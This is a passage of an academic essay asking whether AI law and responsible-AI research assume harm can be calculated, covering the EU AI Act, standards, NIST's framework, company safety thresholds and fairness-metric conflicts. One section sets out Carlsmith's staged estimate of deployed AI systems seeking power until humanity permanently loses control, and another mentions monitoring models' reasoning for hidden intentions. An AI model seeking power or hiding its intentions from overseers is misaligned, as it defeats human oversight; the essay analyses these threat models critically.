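The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. The definition comes from product safety, where the harm might be a burn from a toaster. The Act lists which systems face the strictest duties, so nobody has to calculate this combination to identify them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a listed purpose in a field such as hiring, education, policing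 or public benefits. The European Commission can extend the list after considering, among other things, how many people might suffer harm and whether they could reverse it. The Act has no formula for these comparisons, and politicians and officials can argue about them.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the risk-management system for high-risk AI, requires some calculation. Suppose a benefits office buys software that judges whether people qualify for help with their rent. The company selling it must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to claimants' health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider how officials might misuse the software. It must then take measures against these risks and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The company might decide that the software may wrongly reject no more than 2% of eligible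 claimants. The Act requires it to set such a threshold before testing but does not specify the level.

The measures must leave a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but the drafters did not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the company judges first, and a regulator may disagree later. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggests involving outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. Article 9 gives claimants no part in the decision. By Budish's test, then, the assessment is only partly calculated and hardly public.

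In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) explain why the missing threshold is more than an oversight. They discuss the draft Act, but the difficulty remains in the final text. People disagree about what dignity, privacy and fairness require, and European law usually leaves a judge to interpret a right in a particular case after something has gone wrong. Whoever carries out a risk assessment must instead choose one conception of the right beforehand, for everybody, then decide how to add up different violations and what level is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues worry that companies and standards bodies will make these choices without democratic legitimacy.

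They also give good reasons for wanting clear criteria. Without such criteria, assessments become arbitrary and companies cannot know what the law requires. Waiting for complaints would not be enough, because people whom an algorithm treats unfairly often cannot tell. A claimant who is refused, for example, cannot see how the software handled the thousand cases before hers. Statistics can reveal a pattern that no individual could prove, so a law that gave up measurement would fail some of the people it is meant to protect.

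The Act also contains an example of tighter control leading to more surveillance, as Mökander and Schroeder fear. To find out whether software discriminates by ethnicity or health, a company may need data on people's ethnicity or health, which European privacy law normally protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Lawmakers allowed this only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, but the demand for fairer systems has still widened the legal basis for collecting sensitive data.

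### Prohibitions

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices altogether. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on inferring emotions applies even if an employer shows that the software is accurate or that the workers are happier. Lawmakers described the banned practices as contradicting the Union's values, and banning a practice on those grounds is close to what Weber meant by value rationality.

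Other prohibitions do depend on an estimate of harm. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *Digital Omnibus* adds a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A system intended for either purpose may not go on the market. A general image generator falls under the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Lawmakers therefore applied a test of likelihood to general image generators, although they had condemned the practice itself in absolute terms. It is hard to see how they could have avoided this without banning most image generators.

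The prohibitions also show that "calculability" can mean either that harm is measured or that a rule's application is predictable. The flat ban on reading workers' emotions involves no calculation of harm, yet it is among the most predictable rules in the Act. The requirement that remaining risk be acceptable refers to probabilities, but nobody can predict with confidence how a regulator will apply it. In Weber's terms, the ban is therefore more formally rational than the risk requirement. Mökander and Schroeder put objections to impersonal, predictable rules and objections to measuring harm under one name, but a critic with the first objection should oppose the ban, while a critic with the second should welcome it.

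### Waiting for the standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "translate legal requirements into technical specifications". The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft most of them. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, regulators presume that a company which follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but this presumption gives the standards a great deal of practical power.

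The draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body, for *AI Risk Management* (2026), a company must draw up "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft leaves the acceptable level open. The Act doesn't set a number either, so the company selling software to the benefits office would have to set its own. "Objective" then means little more than that the company has written the criteria down and applied them consistently. This is useful because a regulator can check it, but it does not make a 2% rate of wrongful refusals any more acceptable to the claimants.

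Because the standards are late, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure in October 2025 that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the consultation on the draft, known as the enquiry, goes well. Stakeholders can still comment during the enquiry, but if the vote is skipped, the drafters will deal with comments only in the next version of the standard. Even a sound objection may therefore not affect the text that companies first use. This saves time but limits the kind of discussion Budish had in mind.

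The risk-management draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, and DIN took comments from the German public until 11 November. EN 18286, a companion standard on quality management, was further along. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), voting closed on 11 June and publication was due on 4 August, but the standard did not yet have harmonised status.

Lawmakers responded to the delays by postponing the duties that depend on the standards. The *Digital Omnibus*, dated 8 July 2026, says that the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities would have put the original date of 2 August 2026 at risk and raised costs. In December 2026 the timetable looks like this:

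| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on sexual images; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and public benefits |
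| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

If a benefits office buys its software before December 2027, Article 9 may not cover that software until August 2030, unless the supplier significantly changes the design. The rules that already apply include the outright bans, which did not require anyone to develop a metric first. Article 9 does not apply yet, partly because its content depends on technical documents that committees have not finished.

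The rules for general-purpose models, which also already apply, contain one of the few hard numbers in the Act. A model is presumed to pose "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This figure measures the computation used to train a model and does not directly measure harm. Lawmakers used it because anyone with the training records can count the operations. That leaves little to argue about, an appeal of numbers that Porter would have recognised. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

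### Frameworks without thresholds

The American *AI Risk Management Framework*, from NIST, is voluntary, unlike the AI Act, but it defines risk similarly. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) calls risk a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, though it counts good consequences as well as bad ones.

NIST heavily qualifies this definition in the pages that follow. It notes that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure the risks of AI, that laboratory results may not hold in real use, and that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. This caution is useful because a company with no figure for a harm may be inclined to count it as zero. The framework also asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

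NIST also does not say how much risk is acceptable. Where no established guidance exists, organisations themselves "should define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST concedes that in some contexts nobody may yet know how to do this, and that a risk framework may then not be ready for use. It also tells organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. The framework's activities, listed in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), are meant to "enable dialogue" and do "not constitute a checklist". NIST is now revising the framework.

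The chapter as a whole is hardly a clear case of faith in calculation, though the definition alone would suggest one. But organisations adopt some parts of a text more readily than others. A manager can put a table of scores into a quarterly report much more easily than a paragraph about what the scores leave out. Watson and colleagues suspected that users of fairness toolkits rarely read about the tools' limits, and NIST's warnings may also go unread.

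Two international standards from 2023 follow the general management tradition. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that adapts ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and an organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it meets them. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks by its own criteria, examine how its systems affect individuals and societies, choose controls and audit itself. It must judge how serious the consequences of each risk would be and, where applicable, how likely they are. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or rules out any use of AI.

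This is almost exactly what Power described. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing its AI, not that any particular product is safe or fair. A company could in principle hold one while selling software that the AI Act prohibits. By contrast, DIN states that the draft European standard is not intended for managing the risks that organisations face. The older tradition began with threats to an organisation's objectives, where a lawsuit matters because it costs money, whereas the European drafters are trying to make companies assess the effects of AI on other people.

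### The thresholds of AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models have written their own safety frameworks. These rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company has to add protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs them during development.

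OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the relevant capability. Another is severity, which OpenAI illustrates with the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle the issue through other policies. Of these documents, the framework comes closest to the assumption that Mökander and Schroeder describe, though OpenAI uses measurability to choose which dangers one procedure covers and does not claim that other harms are unreal.

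Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. This harm resembles that of the imaginary tax system that learns to reshape taxpayers' preferences, so a safety team can at least try to measure such a harm. However, the framework treats it as misuse, whereas the tax system does what its government wants.

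Companies rely on judgement when measurements are inconclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than its earlier models because its evaluators could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, although the company had not established that it had. The lack of a clear measurement led to more caution in this case, but it need not always do so, because the companies also decide when their evidence is good enough. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. None of these thresholds permanently bans a capability, and the public has no formal role in setting them.

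### Putting a probability on catastrophe

Capability thresholds avoid the question of how likely a disaster is. Some researchers have tried to answer it directly, much as Rasmussen did for reactors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), broke the danger of a takeover by AI before 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

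| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that are merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
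| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith stressed that the numbers were rough and subjective, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows how sensitive the result is. Raising every step by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering every step by ten points gives under 2%. These results differ almost eightfold, though few people could say whether their confidence in any of these steps should be 40% or 50%.

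More recent work surveys groups of experts about narrower dangers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with a group of experienced forecasters, about epidemics that people cause deliberately or by accident. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to about 0.4% if the models also had better safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. Most of the specialists expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, a model had already done so.

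The non-profit SaferAI published models of nine kinds of cyberattack later that year. Its researchers divide each attack into stages and estimate how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. They then combine the estimates by simulation, which produces a range rather than a single figure.

Reactor engineers had records of real valves, but these researchers rely mostly on opinions, so their figures are judgements in numerical form. That can be a reason to prefer them. Budish quotes an OECD report's argument that subjective probabilities are at least explicit, so other people can examine and revise them. Someone who doubts Carlsmith's 40% knows which step to dispute, whereas a company that calls a risk "acceptable" gives its critics much less to examine. The epidemic forecasts are also of practical use, since they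 suggest that two fairly ordinary precautions would remove most of the added danger. None of this shows that everything important can be counted. Deaths are easier to count than a claimant's loss of dignity, and nobody has produced a comparable model for that.

### What comes with the language of risk

Kaminski argues that lawmakers who choose risk regulation also take on its "policy baggage", meaning the habits and problems it acquired in other fields. She says it favours harms that are easy to measure, and that it looks at totals, so a large benefit to many people can outweigh a terrible injury to a few. It also seldom compensates anyone. She thinks risk regulation may suit AI well enough in many ways, but she wants lawmakers to correct for what it overlooks.

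Kaminski's account only partly supports the claim that AI law rests on calculation. She distinguishes four traditions of risk regulation, and only one, the American style of the 1960s to 1980s, requires risks to be quantified. The other three are American environmental law, which requires agencies to publish an impact statement before they start a project so that the public can discuss it; the British approach, which directs inspectors to the riskiest activities; and companies' internal risk management. She thinks the AI Act descends mainly from the British approach, and NIST's framework from company practice. She finds that few AI laws use risk assessment for public debate. She mostly criticises AI laws for lacking accountability to outsiders, which a law can lack whether or not it uses numbers.

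Under the draft Act that Kaminski studied, an independent body would inspect AI in products that could injure people, but companies would themselves assess most systems that threaten fundamental rights. The final Act keeps this arrangement for most of the uses it lists as high-risk. Harms whose assessment depends on contested judgements therefore get less outside scrutiny than physical harms, which are easier to measure. Lawmakers who wanted the public to settle questions of value would probably have done the opposite. The final Act does fill one gap that she criticised, by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI and letting them complain to a regulator.

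Kaminski's most serious criticism is that risk regulation is "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Regulators assume that a technology should be fixed so that people can use it, and rarely consider whether people should use it at all. Drug regulation instead keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. None of the AI laws and proposals she examined included a true licensing system of this kind.

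Article 9 of the final Act supports her argument. It requires providers to manage only those risks that they can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by providing adequate technical information. Suppose claimants object that software should not judge whether a person deserves help with her rent. The company cannot design that objection away, so Article 9 does not require the company to address it. Parliament or the ministry could still take it up, as lawmakers did for the practices they banned. But lawmakers have already decided that every use on the high-risk list may go ahead under conditions. In Habermas's terms, they have treated a practical question as settled and left the company a technical one.

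This presumption in favour of use does not depend on believing that harm can be calculated. A company could assess every risk in words, consult widely, and still never consider not building the system. The charge of technocracy therefore seems to fit this presumption better than it fits the definitions of risk, since few of the documents actually use those definitions to calculate risk.

NIST's framework covers a question that Article 9 leaves out, which is whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a given purpose. It makes all "AI actors" jointly responsible for deciding this, and also warns that trustworthy qualities such as accuracy and openness have to be traded off against one another. For the benefits office, the decision to use AI would fall mainly to the ministry that wants to save money and the company that wants to sell the software. NIST names affected communities among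 the people who should inform such decisions, but it gives them no power to stop one, and because the framework is voluntary, nobody is required to consult them.

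## Does research on fair, accountable and safe AI share the assumption?

Mökander and Schroeder claim that research on fair, accountable and safe AI reflects a belief in calculation, but they do not examine that research. Several other teams have read large parts of it, and one has catalogued nearly 800 ways of measuring whether an AI system is ethical. Their results support the claim for some of the work, above all the toolkits engineers use, but not for the field as a whole, because some of its best-known papers argue that no formula can capture what fairness means.

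### What the papers are about

The literature is too large for anyone to read in full. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, mapped 17,799 articles published since 2015. Anyone who wants to know what the papers assume has to choose a sample, and the choice affects the answer.

Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 254 papers, mostly from 2020 and 2021. They assigned 38% to privacy and security, 34% to ethics, 18% to explaining what AI systems do, and 11% to trustworthiness. The share for privacy is probably too high, because their search only returned papers that mentioned the word "privacy". Only five papers offered anything towards a definition of "responsible" AI.

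Fourie's *Deciding How to Respond* (2025) uses this review as evidence that the field often concentrates on making AI systems "predictable and controllable", which is close to what Weber meant by calculability. The review's counts are weaker evidence than this suggests, because many of the privacy papers concern techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person's record is in the data. Researchers calculate exactly how much protection the noise gives, but they do so to stop organisations learning about individuals. Such techniques would hinder a government that wanted to track how each taxpayer responds to a new tax.

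Göllner and colleagues' recommendations are better evidence for Mökander and Schroeder's argument, because few researchers say so plainly that a number can show whether somebody has acted responsibly. Göllner and colleagues propose a benchmark to determine how far a system fulfils each requirement of responsible AI, and they want the people in charge of it to "check by metrics whether the responsibility is fulfilled".

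Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, studied the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main venue for the work that Mökander and Schroeder criticise. They sorted all 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand and analysed the texts and citations by computer. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers. Most of these examined gaps in outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation.

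About 61% of the conference's papers were in science and engineering, and about 30% were in the humanities, social sciences and arts. Yet more papers used qualitative methods such as interviews (33%) than quantitative ones such as experiments (19%), and the share of legal, social-scientific and ethical papers grew over the four years.

### Nearly 800 measures

A more direct way to look for faith in calculation is to collect the measures that appear in research papers. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched computing papers, mostly published between 2017 and 2023, for measures of whether an AI system adheres to eleven ethical principles. They found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together accounted for about 90%. The rest covered the other seven principles, including dignity,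 solidarity and autonomy.

They included only papers that proposed a measure, so the papers show what researchers try to measure, but the total can't show how much of the field relies on measurement. One example is a dehumanisation scale, a questionnaire about whether users feel that a system treats them as less than fully human. Researchers have thus already turned Mökander and Schroeder's complaint, that a machine may treat people as mere means, into a survey question. A benefits office could find the answers useful, but they would miss cases where the office treats a claimant as a mere means without her noticing.

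Researchers had measured how often individual users follow a system's suggestions, but Rismani and colleagues found no measure of harm to political or civic life. Researchers in this field have therefore not tried to quantify the effect that worries Mökander and Schroeder, which is that a tax system might shape the views citizens later vote on.

Rismani and colleagues found that only 27% of the measures came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result. They also found no case in which researchers had measured one component of a system, such as its training data, and traced the result to a harm that users experienced. An engineer could learn that a model scores 0.7 without learning whether that score is acceptable or whether anyone is worse off as a result.

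This could mean that researchers trust numbers too easily. But it also means that most of the measures could not be used to run a system of calculable governance, which needs thresholds. Without a threshold, people can still disagree about what to do in response to a number. Rismani and colleagues object to poor measurement and mostly want to improve it, with measures that cover whole systems and have clearer thresholds, although they accept that the right threshold depends on context.

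### What engineers receive

Research reaches many engineers as a toolkit, a package of software, checklists or exercises. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of which technology companies had produced. They chose the 27 from 57 candidates to cover a variety of types, so the sample is not representative.

Most of the toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. One was a small program that generates an ethics checklist when an engineer types a command. Almost none explicitly discussed a philosophical theory of ethics. Several described fairness as a social as well as a technical problem and told developers to consult the people their systems affect, but gave little guidance on how to find these people or what power to give them. One recommended hiring "a neutral user researcher to ensure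 everyone is heard".

One exception, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gives community groups questions to put to officials and software companies, so people outside the organisation that runs a system can ask about it. But most of the other toolkits would offer little help to a claimant who wanted to challenge her benefits office.

Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the literature on how organisations put responsible AI into practice. The obstacles include staff who lack the power to act and an unhelpful organisational culture. Tools that adjust a model or its data do not address these problems. Watson and colleagues' account suggests that toolkit users trust calculation more than researchers do. If so, such tools may be part of the reason. But neither study measured what users believe, and an engineer may run a bias test only because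 her manager wants the result on file.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

The clearest case of calculation in this research is the fairness metric, a formula that compares how a system treats different groups, usually by counting its errors. Two of these metrics became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported on the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have received a "high risk" label. The company behind COMPAS replied with figures that were also correct. Black and white defendants with that label reoffended at similar rates, so the company argued that the label meant the same thing for both races.

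ProPublica and the company were using different definitions of fairness, which Green (2021) sets out in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. ProPublica's standard, separation, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The company's standard, sufficiency, requires that people who receive the same prediction turn out to have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever their group.

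An invented example shows how the two conflict. Suppose the benefits office uses software to flag claimants who may have savings above the £6,000 limit. Of 1,000 self-employed claimants, 300 are over the limit, often because they have saved for a tax bill, compared with 200 of 1,000 employees. The last column shows what happens if the office demands stronger evidence before flagging a self-employed person.

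| | Self-employed | Employees | Self-employed, stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 240 | 120 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 160 | 80 | 70 |
| Share of flagged people who are over the limit | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Share of unflagged people who are over the limit | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Share of people under the limit who get a flag | 23% | 10% | 10% |
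| Share of people over the limit who escape a flag | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The first two columns satisfy sufficiency, since a flag means a 60% chance of excess savings for everybody. But among people who have obeyed the rules, the self-employed are more than twice as likely as employees to face an investigation. If the office uses the last column for the self-employed, it achieves separation, because their error rates then match those for employees. But a flag then means a 72% chance of excess savings for the self-employed and 60% for employees, so the office treats people differently even when the evidence against them is equally strong.

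Better programming would not remove the conflict. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the software gives each claimant a score between 0 and 1, and the scores are calibrated, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 are over the limit in each group. Let *p* be the share of a group that is over the limit. Let *y* be the average score of those people, and *x* the average score of everybody else in the group. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*:

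*p* · *y* + (1 − *p*) · *x* = *p*

Unless the scores are perfect, this can be rearranged as:

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Equal treatment in ProPublica's sense requires *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, which makes the left side the same. But the right side differs whenever *p* differs. The conflict disappears only if both groups have the same base rate *p*, or if prediction is perfect, with *x* at 0 and *y* at 1. The proof doesn't depend on a computer, so caseworkers who scored claims by hand would face the same conflict.

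The office could assign a weight to each kind of error and have a computer find the rule with the lowest weighted total of errors. Somebody would still have to decide how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with an undetected overpayment, just as Kasy had to choose how much to value money in the hands of the sick. The rule might also place most of the errors on one group, and the weights don't determine whether that is acceptable.

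The theorem therefore fits poorly with Mökander and Schroeder's argument. It comes from the most mathematical part of the field, yet it shows only what officials must give up under each definition of fairness, not which definition they should prefer. Weber assigned roughly this role to science. A researcher could still pick a metric because it is convenient and call the result fair, but the theorem would not justify that choice.

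### Critics of fairness metrics

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) took the argument further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, presented at the FAccT conference. They argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and workplaces, and that it is a category mistake to call software fair in isolation. They described five "traps" that result from ignoring the systems around the software.

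In the framing trap, researchers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. For example, a developer may guarantee that a risk score produces no more than a certain racial gap if courts apply fixed cut-offs. But judges follow such scores only some of the time, and they may depart from them more often for one group than for another. The guarantee then no longer holds for the people judges actually detain.

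Another is the portability trap. Programmers value code that works anywhere, so they treat fairness as a module they can move from lending to hiring to criminal justice. Laufer and colleagues' sample of 224 papers gives some idea of how common this habit is. In it, 75 papers used ready-made datasets, most often the same few on incomes, reoffending and credit, and only 23 used original data.

The formalism trap comes closest to what worries Mökander and Schroeder. American regulators have a guideline that treats a hiring test as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. In law, this comparison is only the first step. The employer may then show that the test is relevant to the job, and the applicant may answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have discriminated less. Computer scientists turned the 80% comparison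 into a metric and named it "disparate impact", after the whole legal doctrine, but the metric leaves out these later arguments.

For Selbst and colleagues, such arguments are part of what fairness means. Dismissing a woman because of her sex is illegal, while dismissing her for theft may be legal, although the outcome is the same. People also dispute what counts as discrimination and change their minds about it, so programmers who fix one definition in code are taking sides. Selbst and colleagues thought most individual papers in the field were excellent on their own terms, but they objected to the field's general method. They wanted researchers to study the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself.

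Green offers a way around the conflict between metrics. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it evaluates a decision in isolation, by whether it treats like cases alike. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", starts from the social inequalities that surround the decision. Green takes the terms from theories of equality, but they resemble Weber's contrast between an office that applies general rules and one that pursues a social goal.

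Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm the decision does to those who lose. In the benefits office example, Parliament could stop counting money set aside for tax as savings. The two groups' base rates might then move closer together, which would reduce the conflict between the metrics. The office could also phone flagged claimants before stopping their payments, so that a wrongful flag would do the claimant much less harm. Neither reform requires a better formula, and Green warns against trying to turn his approach into a formula.

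Parliament may never change the rule, and until it does, the office has to process claims and someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a flag. The error rates would also show that the self-employed bear more of the mistakes, so a reformer who took Green's advice would probably need the metrics to make her case. His argument is a reason not to stop at the metrics, but only a weak reason not to calculate them.

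### Safety research and human preferences

Safety researchers study a different set of problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, published up to July 2025. One of the two researchers classified every paper from its title and abstract. Ethics papers often used participatory methods, in which affected people help to shape the work, but these were "almost completely absent" from safety research. Abstracts may leave out doubts that appear in the papers, so this comparison is better evidence about methods than about beliefs.

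Much of the safety work aims to make machines predictable. Researchers try to trace how a network reaches its answers, test whether it fails on unfamiliar inputs, or monitor its written reasoning for signs of trouble. This is calculability in Weber's sense, applied to the machine. Mökander and Schroeder attribute to the field the belief that societal processes are calculable, but a researcher can check whether a model hides its intentions without holding that belief. A citizen can reasonably want software to be predictable so that it does not interfere with her own unpredictable life.

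The charge fits better where researchers try to give machines human goals. In reinforcement learning, a reward function does the same job as the tax system's goal function. Engineers write the goal as a number because the training method requires it, so their doing this is little evidence of what they think about human values. Many of them became interested in safety because such goals can go wrong, as the tax system's goal did when it made everyone poor.

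One common remedy is to learn the score from people. Researchers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better, train a second model to predict the answers, and use its predictions as the reward. With inverse reinforcement learning, researchers instead infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that learning human values and preferences was perhaps the most striking overlap between safety and ethics research.

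Stuart Russell built a general theory on this idea. His three principles are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is meant to make the machine cautious. The theory doesn't depend on already having the right formula for what people want, but it does assume that their preferences already exist and can be discovered.

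Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, reject that premise. They distinguish uncertainty, in which an answer exists but the machine has not yet learned it, from indeterminacy, in which people have not settled on a standard. In the case of the woman whose £6,200 was for her mother's funeral, more data will help if the regulations exempt funeral money and the software has not learned this. But if nobody has decided whether to exempt it, there is no answer yet for a machine to find, however long it observes claimants and caseworkers. Observing them may also do harm, since it requires surveillance.

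Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. Chang had an individual's decisions in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with unequal power, where the choice becomes political. They argue that designers make such choices whenever they decide what a system can perceive, what it optimises and who oversees it, even if the choices look purely technical. They conclude that developers should set up channels through which people can dissent, and treat deliberation as a goal of AI safety.

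A defender of Russell could answer that people also have preferences about how to settle disputes. If claimants want Parliament to decide what counts as savings, a well-designed machine should learn that and wait. This is a fair reply, but the machine would then no longer be working out the best rule from people's behaviour, and Parliament would make the important decision outside the calculation.

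Such doubts come from people who work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Krendl Gilbert was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Russell founded. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences do not capture the full content of human values. They want the people concerned to negotiate standards for an AI system that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the expectation that rational people would eventually agree on one set of values. They think AI should help people live together while still disagreeing.

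Proposals for guaranteed safety go furthest in the other direction. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. The verifier might supply a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

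This proposal is close to the pure ideal of calculability, and it is attractive for some dangers. Engineers can specify fairly well, for example, that a controller must keep the pressure in a chemical plant below a certain level. For the benefits office, they would need a formal definition of an unjust refusal, and proving that the software met the definition would not show that the definition was just. The proposal therefore supports Mökander and Schroeder's charge only if its advocates expect to specify everything that matters. They could instead seek guarantees only against dangers such as explosions and epidemics, and leave questions of justice to politicians.

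### Can a field that criticises itself take calculation for granted?

The belief that Mökander and Schroeder describe appears in a purer form outside the research. Dobbe and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who wondered whether there is "a fundamental mathematical law underlying human social relationships" and bet that there is. The closest equivalents in the research are the proposal to check responsibility by metrics and the parts of alignment that treat human values as a function to be learned. Using most fairness metrics requires only the weaker belief that some features of social life can be counted.

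The field's critics are too prominent to count as rare exceptions. Laufer and colleagues used citations to group FAccT papers and the work connected to them into clusters. The most-cited paper in the cluster on social science, ethics and accountability was by Selbst and colleagues. Kleinberg, who helped prove that fairness metrics conflict, was one of Laufer's co-authors. This evidence suggests that researchers at the conference do not treat the ideal of calculation as settled doctrine, since they have disputed it at their main venue for years.

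Researchers may still take the assumption for granted in their daily work, because publishing a criticism is much easier than changing what a doctoral student has to produce to get a paper accepted. The most-cited paper in the cluster on fairness and machine learning was a technical one, and papers in a cluster mostly cite each other. A researcher can therefore spend years improving metrics while the objections to them circulate in other clusters. Selbst and colleagues remarked in 2019 that many researchers already knew that mathematical definitions leave out much of what fairness means. The measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, many of them from after 2019, still seldom came with a threshold or a link to harm that anyone had experienced.

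Most of the internal critics also want to keep some calculation. Even Dobbe and colleagues expect deliberation to make the options "technically commensurable", so that developers can then build something. These critics disagree with the people who write metrics mainly about who should argue over the numbers, and whether they should do so before the software is built or after it is installed.

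## Do other critics of responsible AI reach the same conclusion?

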